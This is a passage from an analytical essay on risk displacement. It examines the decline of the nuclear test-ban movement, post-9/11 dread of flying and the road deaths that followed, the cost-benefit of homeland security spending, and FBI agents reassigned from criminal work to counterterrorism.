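The fifth explanation, the Vietnam War, looks most like the displacement that the distraction argument describes. SANE's records show that at a board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and proliferation shared item 9 on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. The board discussed them briefly and agreed that the war had to come first. In 1969 SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. A Gallup poll that year asked people for the two or three most important problems facing the country, and 63% mentioned Vietnam while 2% mentioned nuclear war. Respondents could give several answers, so the result can't be explained by their having to choose only one.

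But by the time the war escalated in February 1965, the student union had disbanded and the magazines had lost interest. A student disarmament group at the University of Wisconsin switched to Vietnam in the autumn of 1963, but such early cases are too few to explain a national collapse. The nuclear movement's losses to Vietnam should therefore be measured from its size in 1964, when it was already smaller than in 1962. Wittner (2013), in *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, also notes that many activists were exhausted and returned to private life.

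Boyer treats Vietnam together with the rise of the New Left, the student radicals of the 1960s. Many of these radicals began in the test-ban campaign but came to dislike SANE, which had barred communists, kept tight control of its members and relied on famous names. Their main organization, Students for a Democratic Society, sent organizers into poor neighborhoods and found that residents cared more about garbage collection than about the arms race. In a 1963 manifesto, the group cited the test-ban treaty as evidence that the government wanted to avoid nuclear war. So even before Vietnam became their main concern, the treaty had given young activists a reason to work on something else.

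The evidence suggests that the treaty and the thaw caused the collapse, and that Vietnam was the main reason the movement took so long to recover. Wittner's encyclopedia entry, *Nuclear Protest Movements*, gives the causes in much the same order and says the decline largely reflected the campaign's success.

### What the partial success cost

Whether the 1963 treaty did harm through partial success depends on what the campaign was for. Higuchi, in *Political Fallout*, argues that historians have neglected the treaty's second purpose, to stop contaminating the Earth. The treaty served that purpose well, and people who had joined the campaign because of contaminated milk were right to leave it. The physicist Bernard Feld, whom Boyer quotes, called the treaty an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster".

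The treaty's harm to arms control is harder to establish than its benefit. The National Security Archive concludes that the treaty made it easier to develop weapons by making underground tests routine. This was partly deliberate, since American military leaders had supported the treaty on the condition that underground testing continued at full strength. But the alternative may not have been a complete ban, which negotiators had tried for five years to agree on. If Kennedy had refused the partial version, both countries might have kept testing in the open air. Nobody can measure the loss to arms control, because that would require knowing what a still angry public could have won in, say, 1966.

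Meyer argues more generally in *How to Save the World* that movements against nuclear weapons decline when governments appear able to manage the problem, whether or not they have solved it. Concessions make the next protest harder to organize, so Meyer thinks arms control has helped protect the arms race from its opponents. This explanation does not assume that people can worry only a fixed amount.

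### Seabrook, Three Mile Island and the freeze

Large nuclear protests returned to the United States in the 1970s, this time over power stations. In the spring of 1977 the Clamshell Alliance occupied the site of a planned reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and police arrested more than 1,400 people. In March 1979 part of the fuel melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That September about 200,000 people rallied in New York against nuclear power.

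Weart writes that by around 1970 the image of radioactivity as a monstrous pollutant had passed from fallout to civilian reactors. He told Crease, in *Nuclear fear revisited*, that much of the fear of reactors is "displaced fear of nuclear war". He means this in the psychologist's sense, in which a feeling about one object attaches to another, so it doesn't follow that fear of reactors reduced concern about weapons. Protest against weapons had collapsed by 1964, several years before reactors became a major target, so reactors cannot have caused the collapse. At most they might have delayed a recovery by occupying people who would otherwise have returned to campaigning for disarmament.

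Wittner believes that contamination from reactors helped revive the movement against nuclear weapons in the late 1970s by renewing nuclear fears. If so, concern about reactors spilled over into concern about weapons. He also credits the end of the Vietnam War, which freed peace groups to return to the subject, and the worsening of the Cold War.

Some groups deliberately connected the two causes. Mobilization for Survival, founded in 1977, aimed to eliminate nuclear weapons, ban nuclear power, stop the arms race and fund human needs. That October, Garrison and six other members explained the breadth of these goals in *Survival In The Nuclear Age*, written for the Harvard student newspaper: "a movement too narrowly focused can collapse if its single aim is achieved". Their example was the antiwar movement, which had scattered after 1975, though the test-ban campaign would have been an equally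 good one. They also linked reactors to bombs on practical grounds, because reactor fuel and waste can supply material for weapons and exporting reactors therefore spreads the means of making bombs.

Activists and issues did move between the causes. The physician Helen Caldicott wrote a book against nuclear power and later led the campaign for a nuclear freeze, a Soviet-American agreement to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Background Books*, falling orders for new plants led the movement against reactors to concentrate on waste and the spread of weapons. This partial success moved activists closer to the issue of the arms race, whereas they had stopped campaigning after the partial success of 1963.

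The best contemporary account from inside the reactor movement, Shapiro's *Prospects and Problems* (1980), suggests that the issues also competed to some extent, with the fear of war drawing people away from reactors, the reverse of what critics had feared. Shapiro, a physicist active in a New York antinuclear group, found the movement losing momentum a year after Three Mile Island. Inflation was close to 20%, the prospect of a military draft had produced its own protest movement, and questions of war and peace had become more important. Shapiro credits the pacifists in the movement with keeping weapons on its agenda throughout.

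In June 1982 nearly a million people gathered in New York to protest against the arms race, about five times as many as at the reactor rally three years earlier. That autumn, majorities backed the freeze in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Even if everyone at the 1979 rally had also attended the 1982 protest, some 800,000 of the protesters would have been new, so the crowd was not just the reactor movement taking up another cause. But these figures cannot show whether the reactor movement helped to produce the larger crowd. That would require knowing how many of the newcomers first became involved or afraid because of reactors.

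People had other good reasons to be afraid by then. Wittner attributes the surge after 1980 largely to the Reagan administration and its loose talk of nuclear war. Western Europeans marched against new American missiles due to be deployed in their own countries. The reactor movement probably helped the American campaign start quickly by supplying experienced organizers and a public already familiar with the subject, but a large campaign would very likely have emerged without it.

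Later events also count against the idea that one nuclear fear simply replaced the other. Weart finds that concern about reactors declined after 1986, the year of both the Chernobyl disaster and the Reykjavik summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. If people had a fixed supply of fear, the end of the Cold War should have left more of it for reactors. Weart thinks people became less afraid of reactors partly because they were less afraid of war. The accidents may also have contributed by slowing reactor construction, which left the movement with fewer new plants to oppose. Nuclear fear did not disappear, and some of it later shifted to terrorist attacks.

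The freeze campaign also declined, in a way that resembles 1963. Reagan softened his language and resumed talks with the Soviet Union, but military spending rose and the United States still deployed its new missiles in Europe. This time, large cuts followed. In 1987 the two governments agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, and the American stockpile fell from 23,575 warheads that year to 10,979 in 1994. The campaign deserves some of the credit, though Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War surely deserve more. The later cuts suggest that a movement that winds down after a partial success has not necessarily stopped too early.

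### Accidents with weapons

Nuclear weapons can also explode, or start a war, without anyone having decided on it. Measures against this danger have sometimes conflicted with preparations for deliberate attack, mainly because the measures can make the weapons less reliable. Armed forces want a warhead that always works when the president orders it and never works otherwise. A lock or a safety switch helps prevent accidental or unauthorized use, but it is also one more part that can fail when the weapon is needed.

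In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser describes how nuclear weapons safety competed with new weapons for funding. In January 1961 a bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps towards detonation before a single low-voltage switch stopped it. Engineers at the Sandia laboratory later designed better protection, including components that fail early in a fire, disabling the bomb. From the early 1970s they urged the Pentagon to refit older weapons. The armed services resisted for years, partly because they preferred to spend the money on new ones.

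Other measures met less resistance when they served another purpose or followed a public embarrassment. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American weapons in Europe, where Congress worried that allied soldiers had access to them. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, opposed similar locks because they might delay a launch. But it gave up routine flights with armed hydrogen bombs aboard in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered plutonium.

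Safety measures can also create dangers. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes how, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, a wiring fault triggered a different alarm, the one ordering nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway by flashing his car's lights.

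The sharpest conflict concerns missiles kept ready to fire within minutes. Readiness discourages a surprise attack, but it leaves little time to recognize a false alarm. Suppose it reduces the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from 0.3% to 0.2% but raises the chance of an accidental war from 0.1% to 0.3%. The combined risk then rises from 0.4% to 0.5%, yet a government that considered only deliberate attack would believe it had made the country safer. These numbers are invented, and with others readiness would lower the combined risk. The example illustrates how reducing one danger can increase the other, even if officials have unlimited time and money for both.

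There is little diplomatic evidence that safer weapons weaken the case for having fewer of them, in the way that the prospect of carbon removal might weaken the case for cutting emissions. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline, meant to prevent war by misunderstanding, a few weeks before they concluded the test ban. In 1971 they signed an agreement on preventing accidental war, which came out of the same talks as the missile limits of 1972. Good relations could have produced all of these agreements, so the timing does not prove that work on accidents helped arms control, but there is no sign that this work hindered it.

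### The agency's budget and the Zaporizhzhia plant

The International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN-related body in Vienna, works on both weapons proliferation and reactor safety. Its safeguards inspectors check that countries are not diverting civilian material to weapons, and other staff set safety standards and advise on reactors. In the early 2020s safeguards received about €150 million a year, a little under two fifths of the regular budget. Safety and security together received about a tenth. Voluntary contributions pay for much of the security work, so the gap in total funding is smaller.

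These shares show that governments did not let reactor safety crowd out weapons inspections, but they don't give a displacement rate. The best place to look for one would be the years after Chernobyl, because member governments held the regular budget to roughly zero real growth from the mid-1980s until 2003, so money for extra safety work had to come from other programs or voluntary contributions. Estimating the rate would still require knowing what safeguards would have received without the accident, and several governments were reluctant to pay more for inspections in any case. Bargaining can also make one program's gain help another, since developing countries have often demanded more technical aid in return for accepting a larger safeguards budget.

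The agency's inspectors also do very little about the largest arsenals. Separate treaties covered American and Russian warheads. The last of these, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and expired on 5 February 2026. By then, people around the world had been worrying for nearly four years about Europe's largest nuclear power station, at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, which Russian troops seized in March 2022. Shelling and repeated power cuts threatened the cooling of its reactors, and the agency stationed experts there from September 2022.

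New START was in trouble before the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant was, so it is hard to blame years of alarm about a possible accident there for the lapse of the treaty's limits on thousands of warheads. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used in 2021. The war in Ukraine both endangered the reactors and ruined the negotiations. The experts at Zaporizhzhia would not have negotiated a successor treaty, so bringing them home would not have produced one.

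## Terrorism and everyday risks after 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda hijackers crashed four airliners in the United States and killed nearly 3,000 people. Critics of the American response say fear of another attack led travelers to drive instead of fly, which is more dangerous, and led the government to spend huge sums on a small risk. Decent evidence supports both charges. But a government can waste money on one danger without taking it from another, so neither charge amounts to displacement.

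### Dread risk and probability neglect

A dread risk is a rare event that kills many people at once and that people fear more than its average death toll would suggest. The idea goes back to the psychologist Paul Slovic's work on risk perception in the 1980s. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) contrasts the 11 September hijackings with preventable medical errors, which by one estimate killed between 44,000 and 98,000 American hospital patients a year. Those deaths came one at a time, and few people avoided hospitals because of them.

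Gigerenzer considers several explanations and finds none sufficient. One is that our ancestors lived in small bands that might not have survived losing many members at once. Another is that people know little about the relevant odds, for example that driving 12 miles is about as likely to kill them as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. A third is that drivers feel in control, but this does not explain why their passengers are usually just as relaxed.

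Probability neglect is a related idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how unlikely it is, so they may react to a one-in-a-million chance much as they would to one in a thousand. The experimental evidence is mixed. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) cites a 2001 experiment in which people were less sensitive to changes in probability when the outcome was emotional, but also a large replication project that found otherwise.

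Officials can neglect probability without feeling any fear. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart describe how the US Department of Homeland Security often scored potential targets by giving up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then adding the two. A target with 80 points and no chance of an attack would outrank one with 50 points that terrorists were certain to attack, because the second would score 70. Multiplying the two numbers would have given the first target a score of zero.

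### Extra deaths on American roads

Gigerenzer suspected that dread of flying after the attacks led some Americans to drive instead, and that more of them died on the roads as a result. Airlines' passenger miles in October, November and December 2001 were 20%, 17% and 12% below the same months of 2000. Nobody recorded how many people drove instead of flying, so Gigerenzer looked at total miles driven. The table gives the change in miles driven from the same months a year earlier.

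| Period | All roads | Rural interstate highways |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

The jump was largest on rural interstates, where people make long trips that might replace a flight. The last row compares the second winter after the attacks with the first, when traffic was already unusually heavy, so growth close to zero means that most of the extra driving continued. Gigerenzer instead concludes from this row that the extra driving stopped after a year.

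To estimate the extra deaths, Gigerenzer first estimated how many fatal road crashes would have happened without the attacks, using the average for each calendar month from 1996 to 2000 as a baseline. In a typical month of those years, the number of crashes differed from the average by 3–4% at most. Between January and August 2001 there were nine more crashes a month than the average, so Gigerenzer added nine to each month's expected number. Fatal crashes exceeded this adjusted baseline by 317 in the last three months of 2001 and by 1,188 in the next nine, a total of 1,505. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, so about 1,595 more people died in that year than expected. By comparison, roughly 250 passengers and crew died on the four planes.

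An earlier paper, Gigerenzer's *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), covered only the last three months of 2001 and estimated 353 extra traffic deaths. Other researchers estimated about three times as many for the same months. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan projected the trend between 2000 and 2001 and got 1,018. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, accounted for time trends, weather and road conditions and got 344 a month, with about 2,170 deaths in all. The published version of their study has 327 a month and as many as 2,300 in all. These researchers all used the same official crash records and differ mainly in their estimates of what would have happened without the attacks.

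### Stress, airport queues and the recession

A rise in road deaths after the attacks does not prove that fear of flying caused it. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* objects that national totals cannot show whether the people who died would otherwise have flown.

In 2009 Jenny Su, Alexander Rothman and colleagues questioned whether driving had increased unusually after the attacks. Ayton and colleagues explain that Su's group found miles driven had grown by an average of 2.9% a year between 1970 and 2004, so the growth after the attacks was ordinary and the 0.9% growth before them was low. Su's group found a significant rise in deaths only in the Northeast, close to the attacks, and blamed stress. *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that fatal accidents involving alcohol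 or drugs also rose sharply there.

Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. In the last three months of 2001, the average monthly increase in driving was 27.2 miles per inhabitant, compared with 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Driving increased most in states with many highway miles or cars per person. Deaths rose where driving rose, whether or not the state was near New York. This answers the regional objection well. Su's test of miles driven had used only nine monthly totals, too few to detect a moderate change reliably.

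Stress may still have contributed. In their published calculations, Blalock and colleagues attribute only about 185 of the 327 extra deaths a month to increased driving. Sivak and Flannagan's results also fit badly with a simple switch from planes to highways. According to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving*, the extra deaths were mostly on local roads, and a disproportionate number of the victims were pedestrians and cyclists. However, Ayton and colleagues cite an analysis by Jonathan Baron in which fatal accidents rose more among out-of-state drivers than among local ones, as one would expect if people were driving long distances.

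The American recession, which lasted most of 2001, is unlikely to have caused the extra deaths. People drive less in a downturn and road deaths usually fall, so the recession should have hidden part of the effect. Losing a job may make some people drive worse, but Blalock and colleagues controlled for unemployment and income and still found a large increase.

Airport security is a more serious rival explanation. Flying became slower and more expensive after the attacks, which gave people a reason to drive even if they were not afraid. Rossiter and Dresner (2004), in *The impact of the September 11th security fee and passenger wait time*, concluded that the new fee and the delays would both lead some travelers to drive instead and so increase road deaths, and that the delays would probably have the larger effect. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate of 500 or more extra road deaths a year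 from the new procedures. If that is right, the procedures caused some of the deaths attributed to dread.

Attacks in Europe had different results. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* reports that after bombs on commuter trains killed 191 people in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but highway traffic and fatal accidents did not rise. Ayton and colleagues found that after the London bombings of July 2005, people made 7.1% fewer Underground journeys than past trends predicted and 10.6% more bicycle journeys. In the second half of the year, there were 214 (15.4%) more cyclist casualties than expected, but no increase in car casualties. Most of the cyclists were injured, not killed. Dread seems to do this kind of harm only where people can easily switch to a more dangerous alternative, such as driving in much of the United States.

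Avoiding planes was also more reasonable at the time than it looks now. Travelers could not rule out a second wave of hijackings, and a man tried to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb in December 2001.

American road deaths probably rose by at least several hundred because of the attacks, and extra driving was probably the largest cause. It is uncertain how much of that driving was due to fear. People reduced one risk in a way that increased another, much as governments did when they kept missiles ready to fire. This could happen without anyone caring less about road safety or any road safety program losing money.

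### Mueller and Stewart's break-even test

Mueller and Stewart applied ordinary cost-benefit analysis to the security spending that followed the attacks. A security measure is worth its cost if it prevents at least as much damage as the money spent on it. It breaks even when

N × L × R = C

where N is the number of successful attacks a year that would occur without security measures, L is the loss from each attack, R is the share of the risk that the measure removes, and C is its yearly cost. The number of attacks needed to justify the measure is therefore C / (L × R).

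Their cost of $75 billion a year covers only the increase since 2001: $50 billion in federal homeland security spending, $15 billion in intelligence and $10 billion in state and local spending. Total federal homeland security spending in 2009 was, coincidentally, also $75 billion. It had risen by $50 billion from its 2001 level of $20.1 billion, or about $25 billion at 2010 prices. Wyoming Public Media (2011) gives similar totals of just over $20 billion in 2001 and more than $72 billion in 2011. The $75 billion increase leaves out private security, the time passengers lose in queues and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

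Mueller and Stewart assume that older security measures and a more alert public remove 50% of the risk, and that the new spending removes another 45%. These figures are guesses, but they are generous because agencies usually adopt the cheapest and most effective measures first. A later paper by Mueller and Stewart cites a study of shopping centers in which having people report suspicious packages reduced risk by 60%, while searching bags at the entrance, which costs far more, reduced it by 15%.

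For small attacks that each do $100 million of damage, the calculation is $75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year. Mueller and Stewart describe this as the number of attacks that the new spending would have to prevent or protect against, more than four a day. But in their formula, 1,667 is the number of attacks there would be without any security. The older measures and public vigilance would stop half of these, leaving 833. The new spending would then stop 750 of them, preventing $75 billion of damage. Two attacks a day is still absurdly many, so the spending is not justified even after this correction.

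Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, explain this more clearly and change some of the inputs. They had estimated in 2011 that the car bomb that failed to explode in New York's Times Square in 2010 would have done about $100 million of damage, but in 2014 they raised this to $500 million, about the same as the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. They also raised the share of risk removed by the new spending from 45% to 50%. With these inputs, the spending would break even if there would be 300 such attacks a year without any security and the spending prevented 150 of them. The revised guess about damage accounts for most of the fivefold drop in the break-even number since 2011, but 150 attacks a year is still far more than the country has ever experienced.

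Smaller programs can be more cost-effective. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If this removed 90% of the risk, it would pay for itself by preventing six Boston-sized attacks a year. Mueller and Stewart also consider hardened cockpit doors worth their cost. Their argument against the total increase is no reason to reject every measure within it.

### If one attack could cost trillions

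The result depends heavily on the size of the attack. The table uses the 2011 inputs.

| Loss per attack | Example | Attacks needed without any security | Attacks the new spending would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Small bombing | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| $5 billion | London, 2005 | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | 5 every 6 years | 3 every 8 years |
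| $1 trillion | Nuclear bomb at a port | 1 every 6 years | 1 every 13 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb in central New York | 1 every 30 years | 1 every 67 years |

If terrorists would otherwise destroy part of New York with a nuclear bomb once every 30 years, $75 billion a year is a fair price for nearly halving the risk. The spending is therefore justified for someone who puts the yearly chance of such an attack at 5%, but not at 1%, unless it also prevents enough expected damage from other attacks.

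Security programs face attacks of all sizes, so the losses have to be added together. Suppose that without security there would be one London-sized attack a year and an attack like that of 11 September every 20 years. These would cost an average of $5 billion and $10 billion a year, or $15 billion in total. For the new spending to break even, expected losses would have to be about $167 billion a year. Nuclear attacks would have to account for the remaining $152 billion, which implies a yearly chance of about 3%. The attack rates are invented, but at these rates almost the whole case for the spending would rest on the chance of a nuclear attack.

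Mueller and Stewart's best reply about the extreme cases is that people who fear a nuclear attack should pay for measures against nuclear attacks. Guards at office buildings and body scanners at airports do little to stop a smuggled nuclear bomb. If the general increase in security spending removed only 5% of the nuclear risk, it would be justified only if such an attack would otherwise happen about every three years.

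They are less convincing about how likely the extreme cases are. Terrorism may have a heavy tail, meaning that very large attacks are rare but account for much of the total harm. If so, a few quiet decades are a poor guide to the true average. Mueller (2004), in *A False Sense of Insecurity?*, observes that apart from 11 September no single attack had killed more than 329 people, and argues that extreme events often turn out to be aberrations. But an analyst who relied on the record in August 2001 would not have anticipated the next month's attack, which was about nine times as deadly as any before it. Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 killed about 1,200 people, which is also far above Mueller's 329.

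Insurance prices do not settle the matter either. In 2009 the median premium for insuring a $303 million property against terrorism was $9,541 a year. Mueller and Stewart infer from this a yearly chance of attack below one in 30,000. But the US government had promised to share insurers' losses from a major attack, so premiums poorly reflect the risk of the largest attacks, which are the ones in dispute.

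The 11 September and Hamas attacks are a reason to distrust any confident estimate of the probability of a nuclear attack, including a very low one. They do not show that a nuclear attack is likely, because both caused far less than trillions of dollars in direct damage.

### Deterrence and fear

Supporters of the spending can say that its successes are invisible. If security deters people from attempting an attack, no plot comes to light, and a quiet year makes the money look unnecessary. Politicians, however, have an incentive to favor more security. The journalist James Fallows, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, notes that anyone who does so can never lose the argument, since they can cite an absence of attacks as evidence that it worked and a new attack as evidence that the country needs more.

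Mueller and Stewart count 54 known cases between 2001 and 2014 of Islamist terrorists who planned or carried out violence in the United States. The attacks killed 19 people. Few of the plots could have done $500 million of damage even if nobody had interfered. Officials often hint at bigger plots that they cannot disclose, but when the Washington Post reporter Dana Priest asked for examples, even in general terms, she received none. Apparently, none of the suspected terrorists whom the authorities jailed briefly on lesser charges plotted an attack after release.

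This evidence covers only people who tried or whom the authorities noticed, not those who never started because they expected to fail. Other countries are a better guide to deterrence. Britain, Canada and Australia each spent proportionately less than half as much as the United States, and Britain seemed to face a greater threat at home, yet none of them suffered hundreds of attacks a year. The comparison is rough, since the United States may be a more attractive target and its allies benefit from its intelligence work. But deterrence would have to be extraordinarily strong to have prevented 750 attacks a year in the United States and hardly any in the other three countries.

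Later attacks have not changed this picture much. The deadliest in the United States since 2001, at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, killed 49 people. Such analyses usually value a life at about $7 million, which puts the loss at about $340 million, less than two days of the added spending.

Another defense of the spending is that fear itself does harm, so measures that reassure people have value even if they stop no attacks. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) describes simulations by William Burns and Slovic in which fear rose quickly after a terrorist attack, faded slowly, and was much greater than after a natural disaster or industrial accident.

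The break-even test already includes some of this cost. Of the $200 billion in losses that Mueller and Stewart use for 11 September, only about $50 billion is for deaths and physical damage, and much of the rest comes from people traveling and spending less. Including Gigerenzer's estimate of 1,595 road deaths would add $10–11 billion. One study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing a life lost to terrorism at twice the usual amount. Even doubling every loss would only halve the required number of small attacks, from 1,667 to 833.

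It is also unclear whether the spending reassured anyone. Visible guards may calm some people and remind others of the danger, and Mueller and Stewart blame officials for repeatedly warning of attacks that never came. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (2014), they accept that terrorism causes unusual fear but say officials should not base public spending on emotion. Gigerenzer proposes a cheaper remedy, which is to tell people how the risks of driving and flying compare. The natural test would be to measure fear before and after a security program, but neither the cost-benefit studies nor the road-death studies include such a measurement.

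### Whether other programs lost money

Mueller and Stewart make a strong case that the money could have saved more lives elsewhere. They cite a group of economists who estimated that $2 billion spent on immunization and nutrition in poor countries could save more than 1.5 million lives. This is a claim about opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the money. Whether security spending displaced such programs depends on what would have happened to the money otherwise. If Congress had not spent $75 billion a year on security, it might have borrowed less or cut taxes, and there is no reason to think it would have spent even $2 billion of it on vaccinating children abroad. Cheap ways of saving lives were already short of money before 2001.

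Waste and displacement can occur separately. A wasteful program displaces nothing if it is paid for entirely with additional money, and a very efficient program may take every dollar from an older one that was doing less good.

Mueller and Stewart list possible losses, including cuts to Medicare, Medicaid and education to reduce deficits caused by wars and security spending, but they do not quantify these losses or show that terrorism caused them. They also cite the economist Veronique de Rugy, who found that federal spending on counterterrorism had risen enormously by 2008 while spending on protection against fraud and violent crime had not. However, spending on crime might have stayed flat even if counterterrorism spending had not risen.

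Road safety in particular may have escaped budget cuts to pay for security. Federal highway money came mainly from fuel taxes that went into a separate fund, and a 2005 transportation law nearly doubled federal funding for safer road design. The federal government also borrowed to pay for much of the increase in security spending, so it did not have to cut other programs immediately, though it still has to pay interest on the debt.

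None of the studies of security spending or road deaths compares the budgets for road safety or public health with what they would have been without the attacks. There is therefore no good evidence that either lost money, but if a small share of the security money had come from these budgets, it could easily have gone unnoticed. If 1% of the $75 billion had come from road safety, the loss would have been $750 million a year, most of the annual budget of the federal agency responsible for it.

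Twenty years after the attacks, Brown University's Costs of War project put total spending on homeland security against terrorism at about $1.1 trillion. This updated total does not show which programs, if any, lost funding to pay for it. Displacement is easier to trace in agencies that reassigned their own staff, such as the FBI and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and in research grants on possible biological weapons, because records show which staff or funding moved.

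## FBI agents and disaster agencies moved to counterterrorism

In June 2003, FBI director Robert Mueller assured Congress that moving more than 650 agents from criminal investigations to counterterrorism and intelligence had not compromised the bureau's traditional work, according to Government Executive's *FBI’s antiterror focus doesn’t threaten traditional duties, chief says* (2003). Auditors could check this because FBI agents record how they divide each working day among types of case. The equivalent of 4,639 full-time agents worked on traditional crime in 2003, down from 6,664 in 2000, a loss about three times the number Mueller mentioned.

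These figures come from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, which audited the FBI's change of priorities three times. Its first audit, *Federal Bureau of Investigation Casework and Human Resource Allocation* (2003), found that the FBI had ranked national security first since 1998 but still used most of its agents on traditional crime until the September 11 attacks. Declaring a priority did not move most agents during those three years, whereas Richards and colleagues think that calling AI extinction a global priority necessarily diverts resources.

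### Planned and actual transfers

The table uses figures from the Inspector General's *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Reprioritization Efforts* (2005). The years are fiscal years, which end in September.

| Agents on traditional crime | 2000 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and organized crime, planned | 2,279 | 1,547 | −732 |
| Violent crime, planned | 2,004 | 1,711 | −293 |
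| White-collar crime, planned | 2,460 | 2,342 | −118 |
| Civil rights, planned | 153 | 153 | 0 |
| All four, planned | 6,896 | 5,753 | −1,143 |
| All four, actual | 6,664 | 4,474 | −2,190 |

Criminal work lost nearly twice as many agents as planned. The Inspector General puts the loss even higher, at more than 2,400, by adding the 1,143 planned cuts to the 1,279 agents missing from criminal work in 2004. But criminal squads were already 232 agents short of their plan in 2000, so this sum overstates the loss.

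Field managers told the auditors that they would not accept an understaffed counterterrorism squad or a terrorism lead that nobody followed up. When any squad lost an agent, a criminal squad was usually the one left short-staffed. Counterterrorism squads also had priority for the surveillance teams, so criminal investigators had to do their own surveillance. The FBI had planned to take only 118 positions from white-collar crime, but that program lost about 500 agents. A rule that one kind of work must always be fully staffed sets no limit on how many people it can take from other work, so the number depends on how many leads come in.

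### The displacement rate for agents

The audits allow several estimates of the displacement rate, in which "terrorism" also covers counterintelligence and computer intrusion.

| Comparison | Lost by other work | Gained by terrorism work | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned positions, 2000 to 2004 | 1,143 | 1,013 | 1.13 |
| Planned positions, 2001 to 2004 | 703 | about 1,050 | about 0.7 |
| Actual agents compared with the plan, 2003 | 879 | 845 | 1.04 |

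The rate of 1.13 traditional crime positions lost per terrorism position gained is too high because it includes an earlier cut that terrorism did not cause. Before the attacks, the White House budget office had ordered the FBI to give up positions it could not pay for, and traditional crime lost 440 planned positions between 2000 and 2001. Starting from 2001 excludes these and lowers the rate to about 0.7. The audits give no terrorism figure for 2001, but positions outside traditional crime changed by only 78 that year, so the gain in terrorism positions from 2001 must be close to 1,050. The true rate may be lower than 0.7, since the FBI also moved some criminal work into a new cybercrime program with 268 positions. If all 268 came from the traditional programs, the rate is about 0.4.

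The 2003 comparison, from *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization* (2004), uses the FBI's plan for that year to estimate how many agents other work would otherwise have received. The FBI used 845 more agents on terrorism than planned and 879 fewer on everything else. The total workforce was 34 agents below plan, which accounts for the difference. The FBI has a fixed number of trained agents within a single year, so the rate at which other work lost agents to terrorism could hardly have been anything but 1. Over three years Congress could pay for new positions, and the rate fell.

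The FBI kept growing, but its older criminal work did not fully recover. The number of agents rose from 11,097 in 2001 to 13,812 in 2012, according to TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University. In 2010 the Inspector General found that the FBI had as many agents as planned on its top national priorities but still had fewer than planned on violent crime. TRAC's *Slump in FBI White Collar Crime Prosecutions* reported that FBI white-collar prosecutions in 2013 were 45% lower than ten years earlier and 56% lower than twenty years earlier. These figures imply a fall of about 19% in the decade to 2003. The decline therefore began before most effects of the transfers could have appeared in court, but it was much steeper afterwards.

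### Who took over the cases

The FBI opened 62,782 criminal cases in 2000 and 34,451 in 2004, a fall of 45%. Financial crime cases fell by 40%, and cases in the program covering drugs, gangs and major theft fell by 53%.

Much of the fall in FBI cases unrelated to terrorism mattered less than it seems. About half of it was in cases against violent fugitives, of which the FBI was opening 11,617 fewer by 2003. The US Marshals Service also hunts fugitives, and its managers said they could handle the extra work. Case counts can also understate the effect of moving agents. The FBI opened 485 more bank robbery cases in 2003 than in 2000 with 26% fewer agents on them, so each case presumably got less attention. By contrast, it opened fewer securities fraud cases but used 73 more agents on them.

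The number of matters that agencies refer to federal prosecutors is a better measure of replacement. The first three rows of the table come from *FBI Transformation* (2004), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The bank fraud figures come from the Inspector General.

| Type of crime | Change in FBI referrals | Change in other agencies' referrals | Change in total |
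|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime, 2001–03 | −512 | +4,689 | +29% |
| Drugs, 2001–03 | −1,154 | +712 | −2% |
| White-collar crime, 2001–03 | −1,610 | +875 | −6% |
| Bank fraud, 2000–04 | −1,700 | −1 | −43% |

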